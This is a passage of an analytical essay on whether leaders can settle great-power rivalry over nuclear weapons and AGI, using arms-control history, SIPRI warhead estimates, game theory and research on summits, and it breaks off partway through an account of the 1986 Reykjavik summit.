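# Can deals between leaders resolve great-power rivalry over nuclear weapons and artificial general intelligence?

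## The claim that leaders could settle it, and where the rivalry stands

A leader-level deal is an understanding that heads of state or government reach personally, whatever its legal form. American and Soviet leaders made several during the Cold War, the most important of which concerned nuclear weapons. Donald Trump, the US president, thinks he can make another with Vladimir Putin of Russia and Xi Jinping of China that would shrink or cap all three countries' nuclear arsenals. Some people hope leaders could do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

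### What Trump has proposed

Trump calls the goal "denuclearization", which in most diplomacy means giving up nuclear weapons entirely, as American officials long asked North Korea to do. Trump uses the word more loosely. In December 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported, he tweeted that he was certain he, Xi and Putin would one day start talking about a "meaningful halt" to the arms race, even though two months earlier he had announced that the United States would leave the 1987 treaty banning American and Russian ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In 2020 his officials tried to bring China into talks with Russia. Liang (2025) writes in *Trump Says U.S. Is Open to Nuclear Talks* that they could not get Beijing to attend a three-way summit or commit to negotiations.

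Trump remembers it differently. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum at Davos that Putin had "really liked" the idea of cutting far back on nuclear weapons and that China "would have come along too" (transcript, American Presidency Project). A month later he said he hoped all three countries would halve their defense budgets. By August 2025 he was saying that Russia was willing and China was likely to be, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In May 2026 he told reporters on the flight home from Beijing that he had put a denuclearization proposal to Xi, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). By then he wanted a pact capping the number of warheads each country holds. On October 15, 2026 he told the American broadcaster Newsmax that he would "love to denuclearise if possible" and that talks with Russia and China were under way (Reuters,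 *Trump says he is talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation*, 2026).

The evidence for those talks is thin. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for agreed limits on weapons or on how states test, deploy or use them. That same month, he wrote in *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that no high-level discussions were taking place, and mentioned only mid-level contacts on the sidelines of meetings among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. China's foreign ministry had called three-way negotiations unrealistic in an April position paper and wanted the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals first, the Berliner Zeitung (2026) reported. On November 20, the day after the three leaders met in Shenzhen, Trump himself cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its arsenal,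 according to Abdalla's *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (2026).

Trump has floated four deals under the same name, though they would have different winners: a halt, a deep cut, a halved budget and a cap.

### Why leaders, and why they might agree

The argument that leaders could settle the rivalry starts with their control over nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. Russia and China publish less about their procedures, but there too the decision lies at the top. Each of these leaders would lose nearly everything in a nuclear war, whoever fired first, so they all want to avoid one. On this view, the main obstacles to a deal are officials, habit and the lack of a serious conversation.

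Trump also sees no reason to build new nuclear weapons. He told reporters in February 2025 that existing ones could "destroy the world 50 times over", according to the Associated Press' *Trump wants denuclearization talks with Russia and China*. He expects China to catch up with the United States within five years. If he is right about that, Washington has a reason to bargain while it is still ahead.

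The claim has a respectable precedent. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the American and Soviet leaders, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A year later, at Reykjavik in Iceland, they considered abolishing nuclear weapons. Kimball credits such summits with setting off the negotiations that produced the major arms treaties. He is much less impressed by Trump, and remarks that "saying something and doing it are not the same". Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said in late September 2026 that talks with Washington were long overdue but that experts would have to prepare them thoroughly.

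The flaw in this reasoning is that two leaders can both fear nuclear war and draw opposite conclusions about how to prevent it. A leader who believes that his own arsenal has kept the peace will not accept "we would all lose" as a reason to cut it.

### Deterrence and the three arsenals

That belief rests on deterrence, the theory that a country can keep an adversary from attacking by making sure the adversary would lose more than it could gain. Nuclear powers do this by threatening to retaliate. Each keeps enough weapons that some would survive a first strike and destroy the attacker's country, so neither has a reason to start a war it can't win.

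*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) sets out some odd conclusions that follow from this. Missile-carrying submarines make the balance more stable because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them. Missile defenses sound harmless, but they and fast, accurate missiles make the balance less stable, because a country that might lose its weapons to a first strike is tempted to fire them early in a crisis. Some scholars doubt that nuclear weapons prevent war at all, though the governments that own them mostly believe they do.

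The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the standard outside count. These are the estimates for January 2026 by Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of its yearbook:

| | Deployed | In storage, usable | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
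| China | 34 | 586 | 0 | 620 |
| All nine nuclear-armed states | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

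China's smaller but growing arsenal complicates any cap on warheads. China added about 20 warheads in 2025, and SIPRI expects the growth to continue. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it keeps most of its warheads apart from the missiles. Trump's five-year forecast looks wrong if he means warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as Russia or the United States has now. Freezing all three countries at today's totals would hold China to about an eighth of the American number, while an equal ceiling would either let China build up several times over or force very deep cuts on the other two.

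Until February 5, 2026, one treaty still limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers to carry them. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each heavy bomber counted as only one warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, although an American B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

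That rule accounts for most of the gap between SIPRI's figures and the treaty's. Of the 1,770 American warheads in the table, about 300 are at bomber bases and 100 to 120 are shorter-range bombs in Europe that New START never covered. That leaves about 1,370 on missiles. The estimate for Russia, about 1,596 on missiles, is slightly over the limit. An outside estimate is weak evidence by itself, but the US State Department also judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, though it saw no large-scale breach.

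New START expired without a successor. That day, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty rather than extend the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). No such negotiation has begun. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said on November 20 that he saw no grounds to expect one soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

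### Artificial general intelligence as a contest

AGI has no equivalent of the warhead table. There is no agreed test for it, and private companies are doing most of the development. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general.

Governments treat AI development as a race because a machine that could do most intellectual work would help with nearly everything a state cares about, from economic growth to weapons design and codebreaking. It could also help build its own successor, so a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing, and no government wants to risk being the one behind. At Davos, Trump said AI would be "very competitive with China and others" and promised emergency declarations so that companies could quickly build power plants beside their data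 centers.

The "everyone loses" argument is weaker for AGI because plenty of people think a country can win the race to build it, while almost nobody thinks a country can win a nuclear war. The rivals could all lose control of the AI systems themselves, but that danger could move leaders to a deal only if they took it seriously. SIPRI judges that AI already contributes to many of the systems that nuclear-armed states use to command their weapons, mainly in supporting roles such as maintenance and training. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments issued a statement on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

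### What form a deal could take

Deals between leaders take several forms, which differ in how much a side would lose by breaking them and how soon the other side would notice.

A spoken understanding is the weakest kind of deal. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that after the Beijing visit, Trump said Xi had given him a "very positive response" on a warhead cap. Nobody can hold Xi to that. When the two met again on September 24, the White House announced that Trump had pressed for three-way arms talks, but the Chinese account of the meeting omitted the subject.

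A joint declaration at least gives leaders agreed wording. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence about nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, and they promised dialogue on nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no timetable. Putin remarked that the text would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

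In parallel unilateral steps, each side restrains itself for as long as the other does, without a signed agreement. Such an arrangement can start or end in a day. Russia proposed one in September 2025, under which both countries would keep observing New START's limits after the treaty ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits*, Russian officials say they never received a formal answer. Trump's comment in January 2026 was "If it expires, it expires." Russian officials repeated the offer a few days after the treaty lapsed.

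An executive agreement is a signed commitment that a US president can make without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The 1963 memorandum that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow was one. Using executive agreements to cut weapons is contested, because the Senate declared when it approved New START that any further arms reductions must go through the treaty process.

The strongest kind of deal is a ratified treaty with verification, meaning agreed ways for each side to check that the other is complying. New START had sixteen articles, a protocol defining its terms, technical annexes, data exchanges and on-site inspections. But Russia stopped taking part in the data exchanges in 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits, and for its last three years the treaty worked more like parallel promises.

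### What "resolve" could mean

People who say that leaders could resolve the rivalry may have any of three things in mind.

The most modest goal of a deal between leaders is to lower the chance that an accident or a misreading starts a war. Specialists call this nuclear risk reduction. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches as examples, and describes such measures as less formal than arms control. American officials proposed launch notifications and a crisis channel among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but had not won consensus by May 2026. In July China tested a submarine-launched missile after reportedly giving the United States little warning.

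A second meaning is limiting what each side may build or deploy. The most ambitious is ending the hostility that made the rivals arm. Some critics of disarmament argue that the hostility has to end first, because states build weapons when they already have a quarrel. Maurer cautions that states often negotiate over arms to gain an edge, so holding talks does not show that relations are improving.

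The claim needs "resolve" in its middle sense, which is to limit the competition. Reducing risk is too little, because the world's stock of warheads kept growing for two decades after the hotline opened in 1963. Ending the hostility is more than the claim requires, because rivals can limit a competition while still disliking each other and fighting indirectly. Richard Nixon signed the first agreements limiting strategic arms in Moscow in May 1972, weeks after he had ordered the mining of harbors in North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Trump's own version of the claim in May 2026, a ceiling on warheads, uses this middle sense. For AGI, the counterpart would be an agreed limit on what the rivals build or how fast they build it.

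### The seven premises

Leaders can settle the rivalry in that sense only if seven conditions all hold. Lesser deals require fewer of them. A hotline, for instance, requires little trust and no Senate vote.

1. A deal exists that every party prefers to carrying on as now. If the contest is zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses, there is nothing for leaders to find.
2. Leaders can reach that deal, including where their officials have tried and failed.
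3. They can get it approved at home. An American treaty needs 67 of 100 senators if all of them vote, and Putin and Xi have generals and political allies to satisfy even without such a vote.
4. Each side can believe the other's promise, because it can check or because cheating would not pay.
5. The deal outlasts the people who made it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a warhead limit is of little use if it ends with him.
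6. Countries outside the deal do not undo it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Russian officials already want Britain and France at the table.
7. What works for warheads works for AGI. Warheads are objects that governments own and inspectors can count, while AI is software that companies write, copy and improve from one month to the next.

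## Whether the rivalry is zero-sum

Leaders can settle the rivalry with a deal only if there is one that every party prefers to carrying on as now. Floyd Spence, a US congressman, thought no such deal was possible in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. He reasoned that the Russians would never accept a treaty against their own interests, and that a treaty in their interests "cannot be in our best interest". Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, quote the remark in a discussion of fixed-pie bias, the habit of assuming that any gain for one party is an equal loss for the other.

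Spence's logic is sound if the contest is zero-sum, meaning that the two sides' payoffs add up to the same total however it ends. Chess is zero-sum because whatever White gains Black loses, so no result is better for both players than another, and they have nothing to negotiate about. If even one possible outcome is better for both sides than another, the contest is not zero-sum.

### Building and holding back

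Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build more weapons or hold back. Each cell below gives the payoff to the country choosing the row, then the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Build** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is not zero-sum, because the payoffs total 6 if both countries restrain and 2 if both build. If the rival restrains, a country gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If the rival builds, the country gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines by the order of the four payoffs alone.

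Now suppose that building alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Build** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint restraint is now the best result either country can get. The only reason to build is fear that the other will, but that fear can be enough, because a country that restrains alone still gets 0. This is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone stays put, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Jervis (1978) uses both games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to ask when rival states can cooperate.

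In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the other keeps its word, so a deal needs some penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, a country wants to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will, so reassurance may be enough. Jervis adds that rivals who expect to play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely can treat it much like a stag hunt.

For nuclear weapons, the main thing that could bring that 4 down to 2 is the other side's ability to retaliate. If Russia built a thousand more warheads while the United States built none, American submarines could still destroy Russia, so the extra warheads would gain Russia little. Jervis thought the best situation was one where a state loses little if the other cheats but loses a lot if cooperation collapses, and that mutual deterrence comes close to this.

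Governments looking at the same facts can still disagree about which payoff table describes their situation. When American officials argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could safely survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got there first. Other governments overlook the best outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, and favored building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

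The security dilemma explains why countries that want only safety can end up in the bottom right cell. The steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbors, but Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and any country with a coast had reason to fear that navy. Ramsay MacDonald was probably right when he told the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but saying so did not help. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes states with "fundamentally compatible goals" that end up competing anyway, whereas in a zero-sum contest the two sides' goals conflict from the start.

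Jervis thought the security dilemma eased when defense had the advantage over attack and when defensive forces could be told apart from offensive ones. Nuclear weapons favor defense in this sense, since a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike protects its owner without conquering anyone. But they are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a missile that can retaliate can usually also strike first.

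### When doing better than the rival matters more

The tables count only what each country gets for itself. Realists, who stress that states must fend for themselves without a world government, reply that a state also has to care about relative gains, meaning how well it does compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) summarizes his claim that a state will turn down even a deal that brings it large gains if it expects its partner to gain more. The partner may later become an enemy and could spend its gains on arms.

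The objection is easier to judge with numbers. Let a country value any result at its own payoff minus k times its rival's, where k measures how much it minds the rival's gain. Besides even restraint (3, 3) and joint building (1, 1), suppose there is a lopsided deal that gives one country 4 and the other 2. This is how the results look to the country that would get 2:

| k | Even restraint (3 − 3k) | Lopsided deal (2 − 4k) | Both build (1 − k) |
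|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose each side scores an outcome as its own payoff minus k times the other's. At k = 1 the contest is zero-sum. At any k below 1, both sides still prefer equal restraint to an arms race. But once k reaches 1/3, a country no longer gains from the lopsided deal that favors its rival, even though the deal would double its own payoff. Rivals can therefore be far from zero-sum and still refuse a deal that favors the other side. This is a problem for nuclear talks, because Washington, Moscow and Beijing do not agree on what an even deal would be.

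Grieco's own formula subtracts k times the gap between the payoffs from the state's payoff, so the lopsided deal fails at k = 1/2 instead of 1/3. The preferences are the same, measured on a different scale. Lieshout points out that this formula is less strict than Grieco's claim that states refuse whenever the partner gains more. For example, if k is 0.7, a state that would get 25 while its partner gets 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts it.

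Lieshout's better objection is that Grieco neglects what happens if there is no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Similarly, the more a country fears an arms race, the more unequal a deal it will accept. In the example above, if joint building were worth −2 to each side instead of 1, the side that gains less would accept the lopsided deal for any k below 2/3.

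Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concedes that relative gains hinder cooperation between two rivals but argues that they matter much less when there are more. Suppose a third country stays outside the lopsided deal with a payoff of 1, and each country compares itself with the average of its rivals. The weaker gainer falls behind one rival but pulls ahead of the other, and again accepts the deal for any k below 2/3. Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, a condition that fits the nuclear case fairly well.

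Snidal also thinks relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. That holds for the stag hunt above while k is small. Building alone is still worth 2, because the rival gets 0, but mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3k. Once k passes 1/3, building alone is worth more, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued that a rival's bigger gain is dangerous if the rival could use it to attack and come out ahead, so states should mind less when war would be ruinous for everyone. Grieco objected in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had ignored other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Powell's point still seems to me the most useful for nuclear weapons. It implies that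 k should be low where the only risk is all-out war, and higher where a nuclear power could use its advantage to win a smaller fight.

### What the rivals lose together and what they fight over

Accidental war is the clearest shared loss, since neither side gains from a false alarm. That helps explain why hostile governments can still agree about accidents. In 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centers in Washington and Moscow. Hermann, in a study of crisis stability, traces the idea to a proposal that three US senators made in 1982, when relations were much worse.

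The cost of an arms race is usually a shared loss too. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arming a puzzle because rivals could negotiate the outcome that a race would give them and save the money. They examine three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. They argue that arms control is rare mainly because it is hard to check compliance without exposing military secrets. But a rich country may welcome the expense of a race as part of its strategy if its rival can't afford to keep up.

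A large nuclear war would be the greatest shared loss, but not every leader will necessarily see a smaller one that way. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments about an imagined war with Iran, found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons and warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis. The public's survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do, but the warning is reasonable.

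Rivals can also use their shared fear of disaster as leverage in disputes over things that only one of them can have. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would rather swerve than crash, but the one who seems readier to crash gets the other to swerve. Similarly, a government that threatens nuclear war over a piece of land is counting on the other side's wish to avoid war.

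Territory comes closest to being zero-sum. Beijing either governs Taiwan or doesn't, and any part of Ukraine that Russia holds is lost to Ukraine. Territorial disputes still aren't perfectly zero-sum, because both sides could benefit from avoiding fighting, dividing some of the land or trading it for something else. But leaders who regard the land as part of their nation will not easily agree to trade it.

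Alliances are more mixed. The American promise to defend Japan constrains China, which would like it weakened. But the promise also benefits China by giving Japan a reason not to build nuclear weapons. Jervis describes how states seeking security can end up competing for influence, as they try to control their neighborhoods and alarm others with a stake there. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the generals found a new region Britain had to guard to protect India, each further from India than the last.

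Status is nearly zero-sum when it means being first. Equal treatment can satisfy two rivals at once, but it is hard to extend to a third without taking something from them. In the 1920s the United States and Britain limited Japan to six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to each of them. Japan later cheated on its naval commitments, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, traced part of the arms race to the psychology of national leaders, which would make the leaders who want to negotiate in person part of the problem.

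These quarrels also affect the shared-loss issues. If Washington expects a crisis over Taiwan, it will worry more about any deal that helps China, even one about weapons that both would prefer never to use. In the table above, the quarrel over Taiwan raises k.

### Thinking in zero-sum terms

People also see contests as zero-sum when they are not. In laboratory games around 1960, subjects often chose options that cost them money to cost their opponent more, even in games where cooperating was the best choice for both.

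In the best-known experiment on arms control, from 1986, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a plan to halve long-range nuclear weapons at once and phase out the rest over the following years. They told some people that the plan came from Reagan, some from Gorbachev and some from unnamed analysts. About 90% liked it as Reagan's plan, 80% as the analysts' and 44% as Gorbachev's. Ross called this tendency to think less of an offer because the other side made it "reactive devaluation", and he discusses the experiment in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Reagan's popularity may explain some of the 90%, so the 36-point gap between the analysts and Gorbachev is the fairer measure.

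In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues report that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they were told that Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

Malhotra and Ginges got a different result. In 2006 they had interviewers ask 450 Israelis to imagine polls showing that most Israelis, and most Palestinians, supported or opposed the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for two states. Palestinian opinion made no significant difference, with 48% of respondents voting for the plan if most Palestinians backed it and 52% if most opposed it. Israeli opinion mattered more, with 57% voting for the plan if most Israelis backed it and 39% if most opposed it. Respondents were also somewhat likelier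 to back the plan when the two peoples agreed about it, apparently because they thought such a deal would last. But the imaginary polls only slightly changed what respondents believed about Palestinian opinion, so the test was weak.

Devaluing a rival's offer can be rational. Few people can judge an arms proposal on its technical merits, and Moscow's approval is some evidence of which side the proposal favors. Treating that evidence as conclusive, as Spence did, is a mistake.

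Rivals can also misjudge what the other side wants. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) used a survey of US senators and of people standing in for Soviet officials to argue that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma". Each side most wanted joint reductions but believed that the other most wanted to arm while its rival disarmed. In the tables' terms, each was in a stag hunt and thought its opponent was playing a prisoner's dilemma. However, senators have good reason to tell a researcher that they favor joint disarmament, and the stand-ins may not have answered as Soviet officials would. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) made the narrower claim that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War and that the perceptual dilemma fitted the later evidence. A laboratory experiment by Plous (1987) found that one-sided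 first steps drew more cooperation in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that such steps could be useful if a government can tell which dilemma it is in.

Unlike Spence, most Americans support arms control talks. When Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf surveyed 1,000 US adults in autumn 2023, between 84% and 88% supported talks with Russia and China, with large majorities in both parties, though few knew much about particular agreements. The same researchers later found that opinion on arms control shifts with cues from politicians and experts, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control in the third nuclear age*. Leaders can therefore sway many people by endorsing or denouncing a deal.

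### The case that hostile rivals cannot bargain

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank skeptical of arms control, is the strongest recent statement of the opposite view. Dodge argues that hostile states arm because of their political goals, and that American restraint does little to change their minds. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s, cut its forces and put off modernizing them, and China built up anyway. In the 1970s Moscow greatly increased its strategic warheads after signing a treaty that limited missile defenses. Dodge contends that adversaries use treaties to restrain the American programs that trouble them most and ignore the terms that become inconvenient. Keith Payne's foreword quotes the strategist Colin Gray's quip, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?",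 meaning that limits become possible only when there is little need for them.

Much of this is right. One country's restraint does not reliably lead another to show restraint, and an agreement that does not address the underlying quarrel will not resolve it. Gray's quip also fits the largest reductions, which came as the Cold War was ending.

The zero-sum view fits the earlier record less well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic arms in 1972, during the Vietnam War. The limits were loose, as the later Soviet buildup shows, but both governments preferred them to having none. Dodge's complaint that adversaries bargain for advantage applies to the United States too. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations talked about stability while seeking limits that preserved American strengths. Two governments that bargain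 over who gains more from a deal must both think the deal is better than what they already have. Such bargaining can wreck a deal, but it is also evidence that the rivalry isn't zero-sum.

Rivals have something to bargain over on nuclear weapons, but hostile ones are more likely to agree on avoiding accidents and on loose ceilings than on deep cuts. Agreement on AGI is harder. In July, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an essay titled "Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake". The threat of retaliation limits what a country gains by building nuclear weapons alone, and no equally dependable check exists for AGI. A government that expects the first country to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage will put the payoff from building alone at 4 or higher, and will see a prisoner's dilemma where a more cautious government sees a stag hunt.

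## What a meeting between leaders can add to a negotiation

Two rivals can fail to reach a deal even when both prefer one to an arms race. American and Soviet negotiators began meeting in Geneva in March 1985 but made almost no progress on nuclear weapons for a year and a half, because their instructions left them little to concede. Leaders can succeed where such officials failed only if they bring something that officials lack.

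Leaders bring authority to a negotiation. An arms negotiator works from instructions that several departments have cleared, and cannot offer a concession on missiles in return for one on trade, because somebody else handles trade. A president can make that swap and overrule a department that objects. Leaders may learn what their rivals intend by questioning them in person instead of reading reports about them. They also have a personal stake in the result, since the public will credit or blame them for it.

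### What leaders learn about each other

The political scientist Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that meeting in person helps leaders understand each other's intentions. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks leaders who understand each other can come to trust each other so much that they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Their favorite example is Reagan and Gorbachev, who met at four summits between 1985 and 1988. In 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, that he now realized "how much the human factor means in international politics".

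Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, try to explain why other meetings go wrong. They take four conditions for a good bond from the sociologist Randall Collins: the leaders are physically together, exclude outsiders, concentrate on the same thing and share a mood. If any of these is missing, Holmes and Wheeler expect no bond or a hostile one. John F. Kennedy learned a good deal about Nikita Khrushchev's views at Vienna in 1961, but said afterwards that the Soviet leader had "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that Khrushchev's success in bullying Kennedy encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba the next year.

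The theory is hard to apply to future summits because nobody can easily tell whether two leaders share a mood until their meeting has gone well. Holmes and Wheeler also give the bond between Reagan and Gorbachev a lot of credit for the Cold War's peaceful end, but the Soviet economy could not bear the arms race, and Gorbachev had already stopped deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Europe and suspended nuclear tests before he first met Reagan in November 1985.

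Leaders who get on well can also misjudge each other. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s with how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies relied more on what weapons the other side was building. Neville Chamberlain returned from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 thinking Hitler would keep his word.

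Leaders do not have to like each other to make a deal. At Camp David in 1978, face-to-face talks made Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt dislike each other more (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2017, *Summit Meetings*). Jimmy Carter had to negotiate with each of them separately, but they still reached an agreement.

### What leaders gain from the meeting itself

A personal stake should make leaders work harder for a deal, unless the meeting already gives them what they want. Malis and Smith (2020) found that, from 1960 to 2013, meeting a US president greatly lowered a foreign leader's risk of losing office. They think the meeting signals that the leader is strong. *Cold War Tango*, a study of when American and Soviet leaders sought summits, finds that their time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. Visits also slightly improve leaders' reputations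 abroad. fp21's *Does UNGA Matter?* describes an analysis of 86 visits by 15 leaders, in which a visit raised the leader's approval among the host country's public by 2.3 percentage points on average.

If the handshake alone helps a leader, the leader has less reason to take political risks for an agreement and may have a reason to describe an empty meeting as a triumph.

### Counting summits

Druckman and Wallensteen tried to measure whether summits change what governments do. They counted every meeting between the top American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, a little over a hundred in all, and compared each year's total with the number of armed conflicts in which either country was fighting. If summits had a calming effect, fighting should have decreased afterwards.

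Druckman and Wallensteen conclude that wars prompt leaders to meet but that the meetings do not reduce the wars. After the Cold War, the correlation between summits and American wars was 0.77 for the year before a summit, 0.77 for the same year and 0.80 for the year after. For Russian wars the figures were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68. (A correlation of 1 means two things rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) During the Cold War the link was weak or absent. The link weakened when Druckman and Wallensteen compared summits with wars a year later, which leaves room for a delayed benefit, but they think any such benefit was short-lived.

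Druckman and Wallensteen's study is a crude test of summits about nuclear weapons. Most of the wars in its data were in places like Iraq and Chechnya, and it includes any meeting with a handshake, so the three-day conference at Tehran in 1943 counts the same as a ten-minute conversation between Barack Obama and Putin. The study leaves for later research whether summits lead to arms treaties. Its counts do undermine the idea that leaders only need to meet more often. Gorbachev met American presidents 12 times in seven years. Putin and Dmitri Medvedev, who held the Russian presidency between Putin's terms, met them 55 times in 15 years, and by the end of that period Russia had annexed Crimea and the United States was imposing sanctions.

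Agnes Simon's 2012 dissertation, *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, covers more than 2,000 summits that American presidents attended and finds a small positive effect on relations with the other country. This is weak evidence about rivals, because presidents mostly meet leaders of friendly countries. Individual cases are more informative because they show what leaders did that their officials had not.

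### Reykjavik, October 1986

Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik meeting in a letter that reached Reagan about three weeks beforehand. The Americans expected a conversation to prepare for a full summit in Washington, but Gorbachev arrived with an offer to halve both countries' strategic weapons and remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe, without insisting on anything from Britain and France. In return, he wanted both countries to promise that for ten years they would not leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and would test space-based defenses only in the laboratory.

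That last condition was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Gorbachev feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then stop its victim's remaining missiles. Reagan saw the shield as purely protective and offered to share it. Gorbachev doubted the offer, replying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

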